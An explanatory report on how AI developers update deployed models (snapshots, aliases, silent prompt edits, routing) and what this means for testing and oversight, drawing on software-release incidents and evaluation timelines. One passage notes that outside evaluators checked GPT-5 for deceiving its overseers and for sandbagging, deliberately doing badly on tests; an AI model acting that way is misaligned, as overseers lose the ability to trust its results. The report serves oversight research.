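# Versioned model releases and continuous silent updates: effects on the oversight of AI

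## What can change in a deployed AI model, and how versions are named

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Most users never have a copy of the model. The developer runs it on servers it controls, and people reach it through an app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive answers. The developer can therefore change the model at any time after launch, and users may have no way to tell.

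Developers can make such changes by releasing a new version under a new name and leaving the old one as it was, or by changing what runs under an existing name. The second method is called a rolling update, or a silent update if they tell nobody outside the company. The choice affects AI oversight because test results, complaints and approvals refer to a model by name, and they lose much of their value when nobody can tell what ran under that name on a given day.

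### What produces an answer

The weights are one of several layers that produce a model's answer. Together, these layers make up the configuration, and a developer can change some of them much faster than others.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict text across a very large collection of documents. This takes weeks or months and a great deal of computing power, so this layer changes most slowly. Developers normally release a newly pretrained model under a new name.

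Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the company's steps. OpenAI first trains the pretrained model on examples of good responses. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with reward signals (whether they are correct, safe and liked by users), and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can repeat this stage without repeating pretraining. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in GPT-4o's first year, about one every ten weeks, without changing the model's name in ChatGPT. Some developers retrain from user feedback every few hours.

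The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the provider places before the user's text. The provider can edit it without retraining the model. When OpenAI had to withdraw a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. Returning all traffic to the earlier model took around 24 hours more. Editing the prompt does not change the model's name. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt, and it did announce the change in its *Model Release Notes*.

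Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much. More reasoning generally makes answers better but slower. The product sends this setting with each request, so a developer can change the default as quickly as any other software setting, without changing the model's name. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT. It also lowered a third, the Extended level, by mistake, and restored it on February 4.

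Tools let a model search the web, run code or edit files, and a surrounding program, often called the harness, manages those tools and the record of the conversation. A change to the tools or harness may or may not bring a new name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in November 2026 the company combined its GPT-6.2 Astra model with a harness for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources, and sold the combination under a separate name, gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare. But in May 2026 the company removed canvas, an editing pane for documents and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant without changing the model's name.

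A router selects which model receives a request. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI introduced "GPT-6" in ChatGPT's chat tab. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, that label covers three models: subscribers on most paid plans get GPT-6 Sol, people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. Two people who report answers from "GPT-6" may be describing different models. Routing can also depend on a conversation's subject. For a time in 2025, OpenAI routed conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, and from October it routed them to an updated GPT-5 Instant.

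The last component is the serving software, which prepares the input, runs the computation, picks each word from the model's predictions and often screens the result. Developers change this software constantly, mostly to save money or fix faults, and rarely rename the model when they do, even though the changes can affect quality. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at visual tasks. It kept both model names but advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

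### Snapshots, aliases and pinning

Developers offer snapshots to customers who need stable behavior. A snapshot is a fixed copy of a model's weights under a dated or numbered name. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot over time. A customer who writes a snapshot's exact name into its software has pinned the model, so later releases don't change which model the software uses. OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and Google (the developer of Gemini) offer both kinds of name, though their documentation uses these terms differently.

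OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07 is a snapshot, with the date in its name. The alias chat-latest points to the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI switched it to a different model every six to nine weeks in 2026, on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24. The company recommends other models for commercial products. It also uses the terms "alias" and "snapshot" loosely. *Models*, its catalog of what the API offers, calls the cybersecurity service Daybreak Blue an "alias", while the changelog calls chat-latest a "snapshot" that OpenAI will regularly update.

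Anthropic changed what its short model names mean in 2026. Under the older scheme, a snapshot's name includes a date, as in claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, and the shorter claude-haiku-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version. In 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release, according to its *Models overview*. From the Claude 4.6 generation onward, a name without a date, such as claude-opus-5, is itself the snapshot. An undated Claude name can therefore be either an alias or a snapshot, depending on the model's generation. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that undated names from the newer generations point to the newest version.

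According to the same document, pinning a model's name fixes only part of the configuration. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind the name, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers (smaller programs that screen text for dangerous content) and the sampling logic that picks words. It tells customers who notice a difference in a stable model to suspect such an update first.

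Google sorts its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A stable name such as gemini-3.8-flash refers to one model, which "usually" does not change. The alias gemini-flash-latest moves with every new release of that type, and Google emails customers two weeks before it switches. But Google can also redirect a stable name to a different model. It released gemini-3.7-flash for general use on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it deprecated the model and began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash automatically. Customers who had pinned the older model kept receiving answers, but from a model they had not chosen. At Anthropic, a request to a retired model fails, which is more disruptive but helps anyone keeping records because the customer learns that the model is no longer available.

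All three companies eventually withdraw their snapshots, and their notice periods differ.

- OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns demand a faster exit. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it told customers on June 11, 2026 that gpt-5-2025-08-07 would shut down on December 11.
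- Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. Under the schedule in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, notice for Claude Opus 4.5 went out on November 23, 2026 and the model retires on January 22, 2027, exactly 60 days later.
- Google promises at least two weeks for previews. For a stable model, one recent case gives an idea of its practice: Google announced in February 2026 that Gemini 2.0 Flash would shut down on June 1, about three and a half months later. On its cloud platform, Google sets a model's retirement date only after the next stable version is out, and closes the old one to new users a month before the end.

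These periods apply to the API, and chat apps have shorter ones. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice before removing o3. Only paying users could still select these two models. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 in March 2026, it automatically switched existing conversations to a newer model.

### Three separate questions

How often a model changes, whether the developer discloses the change, and whether people can still use the old version are separate questions, though debates about silent updates often conflate them. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show that the answers vary independently.

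The table's pinned snapshot is gpt-5-2025-08-07, and its chat app default is ChatGPT's Instant model. When OpenAI replaced that model in May 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*. The announced minor update is from October 29, 2026, when OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for Free and Go users. The notice appears in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects OpenAI's own announcements. The prompt edit is from April 16, 2026, when Anthropic added a line limiting the length of replies to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published a week later, mentions no announcement at the time.

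| Case | How often does it change? | Does the developer disclose it? | Can people still use the old version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned API snapshot | Weights never; serving software from time to time | Withdrawal six months ahead; serving changes only in part | Yes, until December 11, 2026 |
| Chat app's default model | At least six times from late January to late May 2026 | Yes, usually on the day | For a limited time, mostly for paying users |
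| Announced minor update | Once, three weeks after GPT-6 reached the chat tab | Yes, on the day, in a few sentences | The notice offers no way back |
| Unannounced prompt edit | Once, for four days | Afterwards, in a public account of the fault | Only once Anthropic had removed the line |

The default model in ChatGPT changed about every three weeks in that period, and a reader of OpenAI's announcements could have followed the changes. The Claude Code edit was a single sentence-length addition, and a user could have learned of it only from its effects. A slower pace of updates would not have made the edit more visible, and an announcement would not have given free-plan users of GPT-6 their earlier version back. Rules that address only one of the three questions leave the other two open. For example, a limit on the number of releases would not help a researcher rerun an old test.

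Disclosures also vary in timing and content. Google sends an email before it switches a "latest" alias, and OpenAI generally publishes notes on minor updates the same day. However, OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10, and the release note that mentions it is dated February 4, more than three weeks later. The entries for chat-latest record that the model changed but do not themselves describe how its answers differ, so readers can use them to date a change but not to judge it.

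A developer can keep a model without making it available to outside users. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so it could later restore access to retired models. Until it does, as Anthropic acknowledges, researchers cannot use those models for ongoing or comparative studies.

### What oversight means here

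Oversight of a deployed model includes testing it before release, monitoring it afterwards, finding the cause when something goes wrong, and checking the developer's claims about it. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring, because only they see every layer. Before an update, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and safety tests, has experienced staff talk to the new model, and tries it on a small share of users. It also monitors live traffic. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model that had been in service for less than a week, after automated tools detected a rise in content flags.

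Outside testers, such as academic groups and government institutes, work with whatever access the developer grants or sells. Regulators need to know whether the version in use is the one the developer assessed and documented. Users see only the model's answers, but there are many users, and they often notice problems early. Anthropic, for example, began investigating Claude Code because users complained, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

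Finding the cause of a change in a model's behavior requires a record of which configuration produced an answer, and the model's name is rarely enough to identify it. The length limit in Claude Code applied to three Claude models in that product but did not affect the API. On April 17, two programmers could have asked the same model the same question, one through Claude Code and one through the API, and only the Claude Code user's prompt would have included the new instruction.

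Checking a claim about a new version often requires the old version too. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, it reported around 52 percent fewer hallucinations (confident false statements) than the previous model on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law. Heise online attributed the figure to internal tests. To verify it, an outsider would have had to run both models on the same questions. The preceding Instant model in OpenAI's release notes was GPT-5.3 Instant, available in the API as gpt-5.3-chat-latest. OpenAI scheduled that name to shut down on August 10, about three months after the claim.

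## How software teams release small changes safely

Companies that run websites and apps were updating them many times a day long before ChatGPT existed. Their engineers settled on a practice called continuous delivery, in which a team keeps its software ready for release at all times and sends out changes in many small steps. OpenAI's routine for model updates follows the same pattern. It is less clear how well the pattern suits a model, because several of its safeguards depend on properties that code has and model weights lack.

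### From a change to a release

Suppose a programmer at an online shop wants to correct how the checkout calculates postage. The programmer edits about thirty lines of code and submits them to a version control system, which stores the program's whole history. The system displays a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, and a colleague reads it. A server then runs automated tests. Some check a single function, such as whether it calculates the right postage for a two-kilo parcel to Norway, and others run an entire purchase. If any test fails, the change is blocked.

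Next, the team deploys the code, which means installing it on the servers that handle real customers. The new postage rule is often turned off at first. The team controls it with a feature flag, a setting that the program reads as it runs to choose between two pieces of code. This lets the team install the code on Monday and decide on Thursday which customers get the new rule.

The team might turn the rule on for its own staff, then for 1% of customers, then for 10%, and so on. This is called a staged rollout. Engineers call the first small group the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. At each stage the team monitors error rates, response times and abandoned purchases. If any of these gets worse, the team rolls back the change by reinstalling the previous version or, much faster, by turning the flag off.

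The main argument for small changes is that faults are easier to find and undo. When a release contains one change, the team knows where to look. In a release of a hundred changes, the team can find a single faulty one in about seven rounds by repeatedly removing half of the remaining candidates and retesting, but some faults appear only when two particular changes are combined, and a hundred changes make 4,950 pairs. Undoing a small release removes only one change, while a fault in the large release forces the team to either give up ninety-nine good changes or write a repair in a hurry. However, a long run of small changes can add up to a large one that nobody has reviewed as a whole.

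### What surveys show about speed and failure

The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program that joined Google Cloud in 2018. In the foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), Gene Kim recalls that companies used to be afraid to deploy more than once a year, and each deployment took hundreds of error-prone manual steps. Research that Kim worked on in 2013 suggested that smaller, far more frequent deployments were also more reliable. By 2015, Amazon was making 136,000 deployments a day.

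The 2025 edition, the newest, draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals conducted between June 13 and July 21 of that year. There may not be another. Coelho (2026), in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*, discusses Google's decision to stop running the annual survey. The wider research program continues, according to Waydev, a company that sells engineering analytics.

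About 23% of respondents to DORA's survey said they deployed at least once a day, and about 24% less than once a month. DORA also asked about their change failure rate, the share of changes that degraded the service and needed a fix. About 36% put it at 8% or less, and 38% put it above 16%. After such a failure, 56.5% could generally restore service within a day, including 21% within an hour, while about 15% needed more than a week.

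DORA sorted teams into seven groups and found that two of them, with nearly 40% of respondents, combined frequent releases with few failures. It concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is a myth, but the data show only that the two can go together. Another 15% of respondents belonged to teams that were stable and slow, and 11% to teams that shipped regular updates on unstable systems. DORA's example of speed without stability is a group that it describes elsewhere as having low throughput. A one-time survey also can't show that releasing more often makes a team safer, because good automated tests could produce both the frequent releases and the low failure rate.

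The findings on AI coding tools are consistent with this. Respondents who used more AI reported more changes delivered and also more instability, a combination that RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, called the unfortunate exception among otherwise better results. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the improvements were "not a huge improvement" and that the figures were relative, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to weak controls, saying that more changes cause more failures unless a team has strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback.

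All of these figures are respondents' own estimates of their performance. The deployment question covers the respondent's whole organization, although DORA recommends measuring one application at a time. As RedMonk pointed out, DORA also changed its measures and how it groups teams in 2025, which makes comparison with earlier years harder.

Vendors' data from 2026 avoid some of these problems but have others. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) draws on more than 28 million automated workflows at CircleCI, which sells build-and-test services. Average throughput had risen 59%, but almost all of the gain went to the top teams. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, uses an industry benchmark of 4% for change failures and found that many organizations' rates varied by three percentage points in either direction. Only about 17%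 of DORA's respondents reported a rate of 4% or less. These sources differ too much to establish a normal failure rate for software that AI developers could be held to.

The number of changes has meanwhile grown quickly. Spotify's monthly total more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the company reworked its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity in response. Anthropic went from about 2,500 merged code changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to a company figure quoted by Coelho's guest, the journalist Jennifer Riggins. These are changes to code, not weights, but the serving software and harness around a model are also code.

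### How much a small trial can reveal

A staged rollout limits both how many people a fault can reach and how much the team can learn.

Take a service with a million sessions a day. The team sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new version, which has a fault that strikes one session in 10,000. Each session escapes the fault with probability 0.9999. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all 10,000 escape is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, about 37%. The chance of at least one occurrence that day is therefore:

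1 − (0.9999)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If a service handles a million sessions a day and a team releases a change to 1% of them, the change reaches 10,000 sessions a day. If it causes a fault in one of every 10,000 sessions on average, there is more than a one-in-three chance that no faults occur on a given day, and the team might then widen the release. At full scale, the fault would affect about 100 sessions a day. For a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once, the team needs roughly 30,000 sessions, which takes three days at 1% or one day at 3%.

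A team can catch a fault only when a person or an alarm recognizes one of its occurrences. A crash is hard to miss, but a confident wrong answer about a drug dose looks like any other answer, and the person who receives it may never complain. If people or alarms recognize only one occurrence in ten, the chance of catching the fault on the first day falls from 63% to about 10%.

| Share of sessions on the new version | Expected occurrences per day | Chance of at least one | Chance that someone recognizes at least one, if they recognize one in ten |
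|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 5% | 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 25% | 25 | nearly 100% | 92% |
| 100% | 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Faults are usually harder to detect in practice than in the table. If users already file twenty complaints per 10,000 sessions, one more gives the team no reason to suspect a fault. The trial group may also differ from other users. For example, a fault that affects only answers in Portuguese will probably go unnoticed in a trial confined to Canada, however long the trial runs.

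### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, installed new software in stages and still lost more than $460 million in a morning. The official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg without it.

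In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program that would open on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Starting on July 27, technicians copied the code to a few servers a day, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

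When the program opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete because it no longer had its counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally ended up holding roughly $3.5 billion of shares and owing shares worth $3.15 billion.

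Monitoring and rollback also failed. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too, and the losses grew.

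Knight had spread the installation over several days but turned on the new behavior all at once. The staging could hardly have exposed the fault, because the exchange's program did not open until every server was supposed to be ready. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. It also criticized Knight's habit of fixing only the immediate problem. In 2011, leftover test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, and Knight repaired that one system without reviewing the rest. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review how it develops and deploys software. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under its market access rule.

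### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a security program that runs on its customers' computers. The company updates the sensor in two ways, which it treated very differently before July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

CrowdStrike ran several kinds of automated test on new sensor code, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content is a set of matching rules that helps the sensor recognize new attack techniques, and CrowdStrike classed it as configuration data rather than code. After an automated validator checked each file, CrowdStrike released it without the gradual rollout it used for code.

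The fault was a counting error. A type of rule that CrowdStrike introduced in February 2024 had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. A stress test in March and four live releases in March and April also used wildcards there, so they succeeded and increased the company's confidence without testing the faulty part.

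On July 19, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a rule that did use the last field. The validator approved it because it was also written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. Sensors tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The broader damage was large because many of those devices belonged to organizations that run critical services.

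Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restart those that had crashed. Microsoft published manual repair instructions and assigned hundreds of engineers to help. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

CrowdStrike corrected the field count, made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it, and added tests that try a specific value in every field. It also began releasing each content update in stages, first to a canary group and then to wider and wider rings of customers, waiting after each stage to collect data. Customers can now choose when and where they receive these updates and can subscribe to release notes, which gives them control and information that more testing would not have provided.

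### Which practices carry over to AI models

Reviewers can read the diff of a code change, but they can't read a change to a model's weights in the same way. After a round of post-training, a developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the result is a list of up to billions of small differences. Nobody can tell from that list whether the model has become more flattering or worse at arithmetic. Reviewers can instead inspect the training examples and reward signals, which show what the developer encouraged but not everything the model learned. System prompts are a partial exception because they are ordinary text. A colleague could have read the line that limited reply length in Claude Code before it went live, but the wording alone would not have shown how it would affect the quality of the code.

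Automated tests are also less useful for chatbots. CrowdStrike could write a test for every field in its rules, but no developer can list everything that people ask a chatbot. Tests therefore cover only a small part of the model's behavior, and passing them is weaker evidence than it would be for a simple program such as a postage calculator.

Software teams also try to keep the parts of a program separate, so that a fault in the postage rule cannot affect the search page. Google Cloud found that teams with such loosely coupled systems gained from AI coding tools, while teams with tightly coupled ones gained little or nothing. A model's weights are an extreme case of tight coupling, because the same numbers contribute to legal advice, poems and code. Training a model to give shorter answers may also change how it handles a medical emergency. This weakens the argument for small batches, because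 even a brief training run on a few examples may change behavior substantially.

Some harms are also slow to appear. A postage error shows up the same day, but a model that agrees too readily with its users may do damage only over weeks of conversation, which a one-day trial of any size would miss. In early 2026, ChatGPT's default model changed about every three weeks, so a harm that took a month to appear would have surfaced after the model that caused it had been replaced.

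Even so, most of the practices remain useful in some form. Rollback carries over best, because a developer that has kept the old weights can restore them exactly without understanding what went wrong. Knight's experience is a warning that the developer must also restore the matching prompt, settings and serving software. Rollback also takes time, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, and it cannot undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

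Feature flags work for prompts, tools and reasoning settings, and a router can use one to choose between two whole models, but a developer cannot attach a flag to a single behavior learned in the weights. Working in small batches still helps somewhat if developers change one part of the system at a time. A developer that changes the weights, the system prompt and the default reasoning effort on the same day has seven possible explanations for a new fault, counting combinations. If it changes them a week apart, it can compare behavior before and after each change, though harms that appear slowly would still be hard to trace to one of them.

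Staged rollout still catches faults that are common and easy to recognize. For rare or subtle ones, developers need longer stages and people to read samples of the answers, because error counts will not be enough. Staging also makes outside oversight harder. While it lasts, two versions run under one name, and a researcher who tests the service may not know which one answered. A version label on each response would solve this.

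As with CrowdStrike's updates, the checks on a change to an AI system should depend on what the change can do, not on whether engineers class it as code or configuration. A system prompt edit takes minutes and can reach every user, which makes it the closest AI equivalent of the file that CrowdStrike released in July 2024. CrowdStrike's customers could stay on an older version of its sensor, but the faulty content still reached any version from 7.11 onward. Pinning a Claude model leaves a similar gap, because it fixes the weights but not the software around them.

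## How much time an update leaves for testing before release

A staged rollout finds faults only after some users have the new version. To find them earlier, a developer has to test the model before release, and the time testers have with it (the evaluation window) limits what they can find. This window has sometimes lasted months for a newly pretrained model. When updates arrive every three weeks, as ChatGPT's new default models did in early 2026, a developer cannot test each one for months before starting on the next.

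### What testers do with the time

Testing usually begins with automated suites. A program sends the model thousands of questions, and another program, often a second model, scores the answers. Developers can run the questions in parallel on many machines, so a suite of short questions takes only hours. Tests of longer tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, take more time because a single attempt can run for hours, but nobody has to watch the model while it works.

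Experts then try to draw harmful behavior out of the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked specialists to test whether ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 could help someone do dangerous biology. They used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. Each specialist devised a scenario, worked through it from start to finish, and scored how much the model would help an expert or a novice. Software can't replace much of this work, because it depends on the judgment of people who know laboratory work.

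Outside evaluators also run their own experiments. For GPT-5, they studied whether the model could carry out long tasks alone, plan laboratory work, attack computer systems and deceive its overseers. OpenAI gave some of them versions with fewer safeguards. Others could read the model's intermediate reasoning, which helped them look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. This access requires confidentiality agreements and security controls.

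For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its experiments, because few other organizations could run them. The review took several weeks and led the company to change its tests. In its account, OpenAI does not state how many days any outside group had with GPT-5.

The remaining time goes to analysis, fixes and retests. Analysts read records of the tests to learn, for example, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill or because a tool broke. If they find a serious fault, the developer trains the model further or adds a filter, then tests again. These steps have to happen in order, so extra staff can shorten them only so far. An imaginary 21-day evaluation might look like this:

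| Stage | Days | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 1 | Nearly everything |
| Expert probing and outside experiments, side by side | 10 | Generate attacks and sort answers, while people design the experiments and judge the results |
| Analysis | 4 | Flag unusual records for people to read |
| Fixes | 3 | Run the training, once people have chosen a remedy |
| Retests | 3 | Repeat the automated tests, but not the expert probing |

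Even if the automated tests and the retests took no time, the other steps would still take 17 days. A seven-day window would fit the automated tests and six days of probing, but would leave no time for analysis or repair. If testers found a fault, the developer would have to delay the release or go ahead without understanding the fault.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced its testing time. According to a summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3, a reasoning model, had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week and that one called the change "reckless". The Financial Times's sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

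They also described less thorough testing. OpenAI had committed to checking how far a model could help with misuse such as developing biological weapons. This involves fine-tuning the model, or training it further on specialist data. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini included such a result only for GPT-4o, an older model.

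OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests and that it documents its methods openly.

Automation probably explains part of the reduction, but it can't explain the missing fine-tuning results, because fine-tuning requires custom data and outside experts. However, the comparison may exaggerate the change, because the six months appear to cover the whole testing period for GPT-4, while the "days" refer to how long testers had access to o3. Both figures are also for new models with new names, so they don't show how long OpenAI tested its updates to GPT-4o.

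On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the US government's request. The administration had cleared a broad launch by July 8, twelve days later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on June 26, so those twelve days were in addition to any testing it had already done.

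### When testers examine an earlier checkpoint

Developers can give testers more time by sharing a checkpoint saved before training ends. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. A former technical employee called it bad practice to rely on such tests, but the company said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

Suppose outside testers find that a checkpoint from June 1 cannot write a working attack on a certain kind of server. The developer spends two more weeks training the model to program and releases the result on June 15. The failure on June 1 is weak evidence about the released model, because the model may have learned the missing skill in those two weeks. If the June 1 checkpoint had succeeded, the released model could probably write the attack too, unless the developer had trained the ability away or blocked it. Early tests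 are therefore better at establishing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. With a trait such as flattery, further training can push the model in either direction, so an early result is weak evidence whether or not testers found the trait.

OpenAI's defense could be true of the weights and the model could still behave unexpectedly, since even brief retraining can alter behavior and the rest of the configuration may differ. A developer could support the claim by running its automated tests on both checkpoints, publishing both sets of scores and describing the training in between, but the expert probing results would still come only from the earlier checkpoint.

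Some mismatch between the tested model and the released one is hard to avoid, even with plenty of time. When testers find a fault and the developer retrains the model to remove it, the retraining produces a new checkpoint that the testers haven't examined. The public gets the weights that were tested only if the last round of testing leads to no further training.

The mismatch also affects what testers may publish. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI released, researchers may publish noncommercial work based on a generally available version. They need the company's written approval to publish results from versions that were never released to the public. Without it, even results that aren't trade secrets stay confidential for two years. A tester who finds a problem in an early checkpoint may have to repeat the experiment on the released model before writing about it freely.

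### Seventeen evaluations a year

If one team needs 21 days for a full evaluation and starts the next one immediately, it can finish 17 in a year:

365 days ÷ 21 days ≈ 17

A developer that retrains from user feedback every five hours can make far more checkpoints than that:

8,760 hours ÷ 5 hours = 1,752

If a team takes three weeks to examine a checkpoint and the developer makes about 100 more in that time, the team can examine about 1% of them. Roughly 100 teams could cover every checkpoint, but each result would still arrive three weeks late, when the model in use was 100 checkpoints newer.

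A developer could slow down and release one version every 21 days, so that testers could examine each one and users would get the version that had passed. But known faults, including security holes, would remain in use longer, and a company that waited when its competitors did not would fall behind them. Each release would also combine about 100 rounds of training, with the drawbacks of any large batch of changes.

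Testing only some updates takes less work but leaves long gaps between the updates tested. Suppose the team selects the newest checkpoint every 21 days, and a lasting fault appears just after a selection. Users could be exposed to the fault for six weeks, because the team won't select a faulty checkpoint for another 21 days and will then need 21 more to finish testing it. Choosing updates by how much they change would be better than choosing them by date, but the developer would then need a rule for what counts as a large change, and laws and company policies define that differently.

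A third approach is to test the most capable version and leave a safety margin. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse to estimate the worst that others could do with it, and a developer can apply the same idea to updates. If 50 points on a hacking test would be dangerous, a worst-case version scores 30, and no past update has added more than 2 points, the margin would cover ten updates. That would last nearly two years at GPT-4o's early pace of one update every ten weeks, but about two days at one every five hours, unless the smaller updates also add fewer points. The approach suits dangerous skills, where developers can rank versions from less to more capable. It is much less useful for manipulation or bad medical advice, because the most capable version is not necessarily the worst behaved.

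Automation is the only one of these responses that can test every checkpoint without slowing the cycle. A suite that finishes in four hours fits between two training runs. If it wrongly flags 1% of sound checkpoints, people will have to investigate 17 or 18 false alarms each year, which is about five weeks of work at two days each. The greater weakness is that any fixed suite has narrow coverage.

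The most workable plan for a developer that updates often is probably to run automated tests on every checkpoint, run full evaluations on a regular schedule, and hold back any checkpoint whose scores move outside the margin. If a developer updates every three weeks, one team could nearly keep up with full evaluations, but a single delay would put it behind.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

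The US government created its own evaluation window in 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models cross a threshold and qualify as a "covered frontier model".

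The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

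The 30 days are a maximum. Developers don't have to wait a month, or for federal testers to finish, before release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order also rules out using its section on the review to create a mandatory license or permit. The length was a compromise between the limit of up to 90 days in a May draft and the 14 days some industry officials wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

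Thirty days would be enough for the hypothetical evaluation above, but the order does not mention updates to released models. It covers models "under development", and its clause against licensing refers to "new AI models". Since it defines neither "model" nor "release", a developer could treat a heavily retrained checkpoint as a new model and submit it. The order does not require this, nor does it require another review when a covered model changes. The benchmark concerns only cyber capabilities, so it also would not cover an update that made a chatbot more flattering.

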